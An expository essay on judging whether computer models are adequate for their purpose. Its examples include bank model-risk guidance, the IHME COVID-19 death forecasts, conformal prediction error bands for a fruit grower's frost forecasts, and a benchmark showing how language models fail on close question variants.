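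Part of the quarrel was over words. Engineers use "verify" to mean only checking that a computer program solves its equations correctly. Suppose an engineer calculates the stress in a beam on a coarse grid, halves the grid spacing twice, and gets 10.80, 10.20 and 10.05. The second change is a quarter of the first, as it should be for a common type of program, so the engineer can conclude, without measuring a beam, that the exact solution of the equations must be close to 10.00. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, judged that people can do this kind of checking with a high degree of confidence. The bottleneck, in their view, is validation, which means checking the equations against the world.

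### Adequate for which purpose?

Parker, a philosopher of science, argued in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that the dispute can be avoided by asking only whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. In Parker's view, this depends on how well the model represents its target, but also on who uses it, how and in what circumstances. A storm model that takes three hours to run is useless for a warning due in twenty minutes, however well it represents storms. Friedman had also judged economic theories by their purpose, but the only purpose he counted was prediction, whereas a model can also be meant to explain something.

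Several climate models released around 2020 warmed by more than 5°C when carbon dioxide doubled, more than most other evidence supports. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. This is reasonable, because a model that warms too fast may still be right about how much more rain falls for each degree of warming.

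Adequacy for purpose can be judged only if the purpose is known. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that it can be a poor test because the people who generate data are often not the people who use them. Wallis's example comes from research on microbes, but the ERA5 weather record has the same problem. ECMWF made it to describe past weather. Other people then trained neural networks on it to forecast cyclones, and the networks reproduced its underestimates of wind speed.

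Even with a clear purpose, people can mistake a result about the model for a result about the world. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, gave this mistake its name. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 years of weather, and the river overtops a planned wall in 10 of them. The 1 per cent is a fact about the simulations. If the engineers also see a one in ten chance that the simulator is badly wrong, and think that the river would then overtop the wall in 20 per cent of years, the yearly risk is

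0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

A wall that is "optimal" in the simulator would be far too low. Thompson and Smith recommend basing decisions on estimates of real quantities, with the uncertainty stated. When forecasts are repeated often, as with daily weather, forecasters can get these estimates by comparing old forecasts with what happened. They can't do this for the climate of 2100, so experts have to judge how wrong the model may be.

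### Rules for banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told banks how to manage "model risk", the possibility of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused models. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, has four main demands:

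- The bank states what a model is for before building it, and documents the theory behind it.
- People with no stake in the model look for its faults. The regulators called this "effective challenge", and added that these people need the skill to find faults and the standing to get them fixed.
- Staff compare the model's forecasts with outcomes for as long as the bank uses it, and set a threshold for acceptable error. They review every model at least once a year.
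- The bank tests the model with extreme inputs to find where it breaks down, and restricts its use accordingly. It rejects a model whose faults are too severe to fix.

The regulators required back-testing even when a model had passed a held-out test. Back-testing compares forecasts with outcomes from a period not used to build the model. Suppose a model gives the daily loss that a trading desk should exceed on only one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, the desk should see two or three larger losses. If the model is right and the days are independent, ten or more would occur in only about 3 years out of 10,000. The regulators also wanted banks to check whether the large losses clustered. They knew that users seldom question a model whose errors benefit them, and that risk estimates tend to become too optimistic in good times.

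In April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with a shorter text. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It keeps the provisions on stated purpose, effective challenge and monitoring, but drops the yearly review.

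The Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also puts less emphasis on theory. In 2011 the regulators wanted published research to support a model's theory and logic. The 2026 text says that, for some models, a bank may find it more practical to compare them with other models, or to measure what drives their output, than to evaluate their theory. This is a step towards Breiman's view that forecasts matter more than equations. The approach suits models for which nobody has a theory, but the comparison is weak evidence if all the models were trained on data from the same few prosperous years.

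The April guidance left out generative AI and AI agents. In November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess them. It uses the term "super intelligence", which a recent executive order had introduced for artificial intelligence in general. Examiners are to give more weight to the consequences of failure than to how advanced a system is, so a simple program that can make payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated one that only drafts documents. The framework creates no binding requirements either. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework covers monitoring for rare, harmful events as well as average performance.

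### A bell curve for an epidemic

The 2011 guidance warned banks against using a model outside the conditions for which they had designed it. An early forecast of the COVID-19 epidemic shows how badly this can go. In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published forecasts of deaths that the White House soon cited. The first versions did not represent infection at all. They assumed that the total number of deaths in each place by day t would follow

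D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))],

where erf is a standard S-shaped function, p is the final total, β the date of the peak and α the steepness. The researchers based the shape partly on Wuhan, where a very strict lockdown had ended the outbreak. Under this formula daily deaths trace a bell curve, so they must fall as fast as they rose.

The model worked state by state, so the national figures give only a rough idea of its error. US deaths rose from about 200 a day in late March to about 2,200 in mid-April. A symmetrical curve would have returned to 200 about three weeks later, but in the second week of May more than 1,500 people were still dying each day. In early April IHME forecast about 60,000 deaths by 4 August. Actual deaths passed 60,000 before the end of April and 150,000 by 4 August.

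The error bands were also unreliable. Roman Marchant and colleagues found in 2020 that the next day's deaths fell outside the first model's 95 per cent bands as much as 70 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 5 per cent. Later versions had wider bands that contained more of the outcomes, but they were too wide to be much use to policymakers.

An elementary theory of epidemics would have exposed the faulty assumption that deaths fall as fast as they rose. The rate of increase depends on how many people each case infects before a lockdown, and the rate of decline depends on how many each case infects afterwards, so the two need not be equal. If each case infects 0.9 others about five days later, infections shrink by 10 per cent every five days, and 2,200 deaths a day become about 1,400 after three weeks. Nobody knew in early April that the number would be near 0.9, and models built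 on infection also made bad forecasts, because their makers had to guess how people would behave. But users of those models could see which guess mattered. In early May IHME added a model of infection, and its forecast of deaths by 4 August nearly doubled, from about 72,000 to about 134,000.

### An error band for any model

Conformal prediction is a method for putting an error band around the forecasts of any model, however poorly the model represents the world. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed it from the late 1990s. Imagine a fruit grower who gets forecasts of the night's lowest temperature from a neural network and knows nothing about how it works. The grower can make a 90 per cent band in three steps:

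1. Take 99 past forecasts for nights that played no part in training the network, and note how far each was from the temperature in the orchard.
2. Sort the 99 errors by size and pick the 90th smallest. Say it is 1.8 degrees.
3. Read each new forecast as that temperature plus or minus 1.8 degrees.

If tonight resembles the other nights, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the hundred errors (tonight's and the 99 old ones), from smallest to largest. The band fails only when tonight's error is one of the ten largest, which has a 10 per cent chance. In general, with n past errors and a target c, the user picks the error whose rank is (n + 1)c, rounded up. The coverage, meaning the share of new cases that fall inside the band, is then between c and c + 1/(n + 1), provided no two errors are equal. For 99 errors and a 90 per cent target, that means 90 to 91 per cent.

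The grower needs no theory of frost and does not have to assume the errors follow a normal curve. But the 90 percent coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 nights the grower might have drawn. For a particular set, the true coverage will typically be within about three percentage points of 90.

The bigger risk is that new nights stop resembling the old ones. Suppose the network's makers change the data it starts from, and every forecast comes out 2 degrees too warm. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the band contains the true temperature on only 43 per cent of nights, or 14 per cent if forecasts are 3 degrees too warm. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting the band after every forecast. A grower who accepts misses on 10 per cent of nights might lower the target miss rate to 5.5 per cent after a miss, which widens the band, and raise it by half a percentage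 point after each success. This keeps the long-run average near 90 per cent whatever happens, but the band widens only after a miss, and the grower may lose the crop on the first one.

Even if nothing changes, the 90 per cent is an average over all nights. Clear, still nights are often the hardest to forecast, because the ground loses heat quickly and cold air collects in hollows. If one night in ten is like that, the band could be right on 90 per cent of nights and still be wrong on every clear, still night, when frost is most likely.

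Average scores can hide the weaknesses of language models in the same way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and the researchers kept only questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. But the researchers estimated that these five would answer all four variants correctly four times over, or 16 times in a row, an average of 85.8 per cent of the time.

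If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get 16 in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The best models did better because their errors tend to fall on the same questions each time. People were right 90.8 per cent of the time on a single try at one question from each group, but nobody tested them repeatedly.

A user who has seen a language model answer three questions correctly can't be sure that it will answer a fourth that looks just like them, which makes the model's domain of validity hard to find. Among the twelve best models, most groups of similar questions with any failure had only one variant that caused trouble. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused very few errors. By contrast, the error of Ptolemy's equant grows smoothly as an orbit gets less circular,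 so an astronomer can anticipate where it will become a problem.

### From the decision to the fallback

A careful user now starts with the decision and works out how much error is acceptable. Suppose heating the orchard costs $1,000 a night, and a temperature below −2 °C destroys $20,000 worth of blossom. Heating is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a frost is above 1,000/20,000, or 5 per cent. If the forecasts err on the warm and the cold side equally often, about 5 per cent of nights are colder than the lower end of the 90 per cent band, which is 1.8 degrees below the forecast. The grower should therefore heat whenever the forecast is below −0.2 °C. An error of 3 degrees on a mild night costs nothing. People often go wrong by accepting whatever error measure came with the model, such as the average over a year, which a few frosty nights barely affect.

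The user then writes down the domain of validity, for example this orchard, in April and May, with this version of the network. The danger is overlooking a condition. When ECMWF changed the analysis that its learned weather model starts from, the model's errors grew, although the weather itself had not changed. Testing alone cannot produce the list of conditions, because even ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations. Theory is most useful at this step. Anyone who knows how the ground cools at night will include cloud, wind and the slope of the land, and will calibrate a separate band for clear, still nights.

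Comparing the model with a simple baseline needs no theory. The grower can forecast that tonight will be as cold as last night and check whether the network does better. Google's flu estimates did worse than official figures that were already out of date. The comparison misleads if the baseline is weak or if someone has carefully tuned only the network.

The next step is to test on shifted cases. The grower could set the band using the milder nights and check it on the coldest ones, much as researchers withheld strong cyclones when training a weather network. Such tests are enough if they cover every kind of case that will come up. They usually fail because the change that occurs is not the one that was tested, and nobody can test a change before it is made. If the grower removes a hedge at the bottom of the slope, cold air that used to collect behind it will drain away, and the 99 old errors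 may no longer apply. A grower who knows that cold air flows downhill can at least predict that the orchard will get warmer. For waste that must stay buried for 10,000 years, tests cannot cover the whole period, so the case for safety has to rest largely on theory.

Once the model is in use, the grower can monitor it mostly by counting how often the temperature falls outside the forecast band. In a spring of 30 nights, a 90 per cent band should miss about three times. If it is still working, it will miss seven or more times in only about one spring out of 40. If the forecasts became 2 degrees too warm, the grower would typically see seven misses within two weeks. Monitoring fails when outcomes arrive late or when people act on the forecasts. If the grower heats the orchard, the thermometer there will read warmer than the forecast and a good network will look wrong, so the grower needs a second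 thermometer outside the heated area.

The last step is to keep a fallback, which for the grower could be an alarm on a thermometer at the lowest point of the orchard. A fallback is no help if it depends on the same data as the model, or if nobody remembers how to use it. ECMWF still runs its physics model alongside the learned one. It could not switch the physics model off, because the learned model in daily use starts each forecast from an analysis that the physics model helps to produce.
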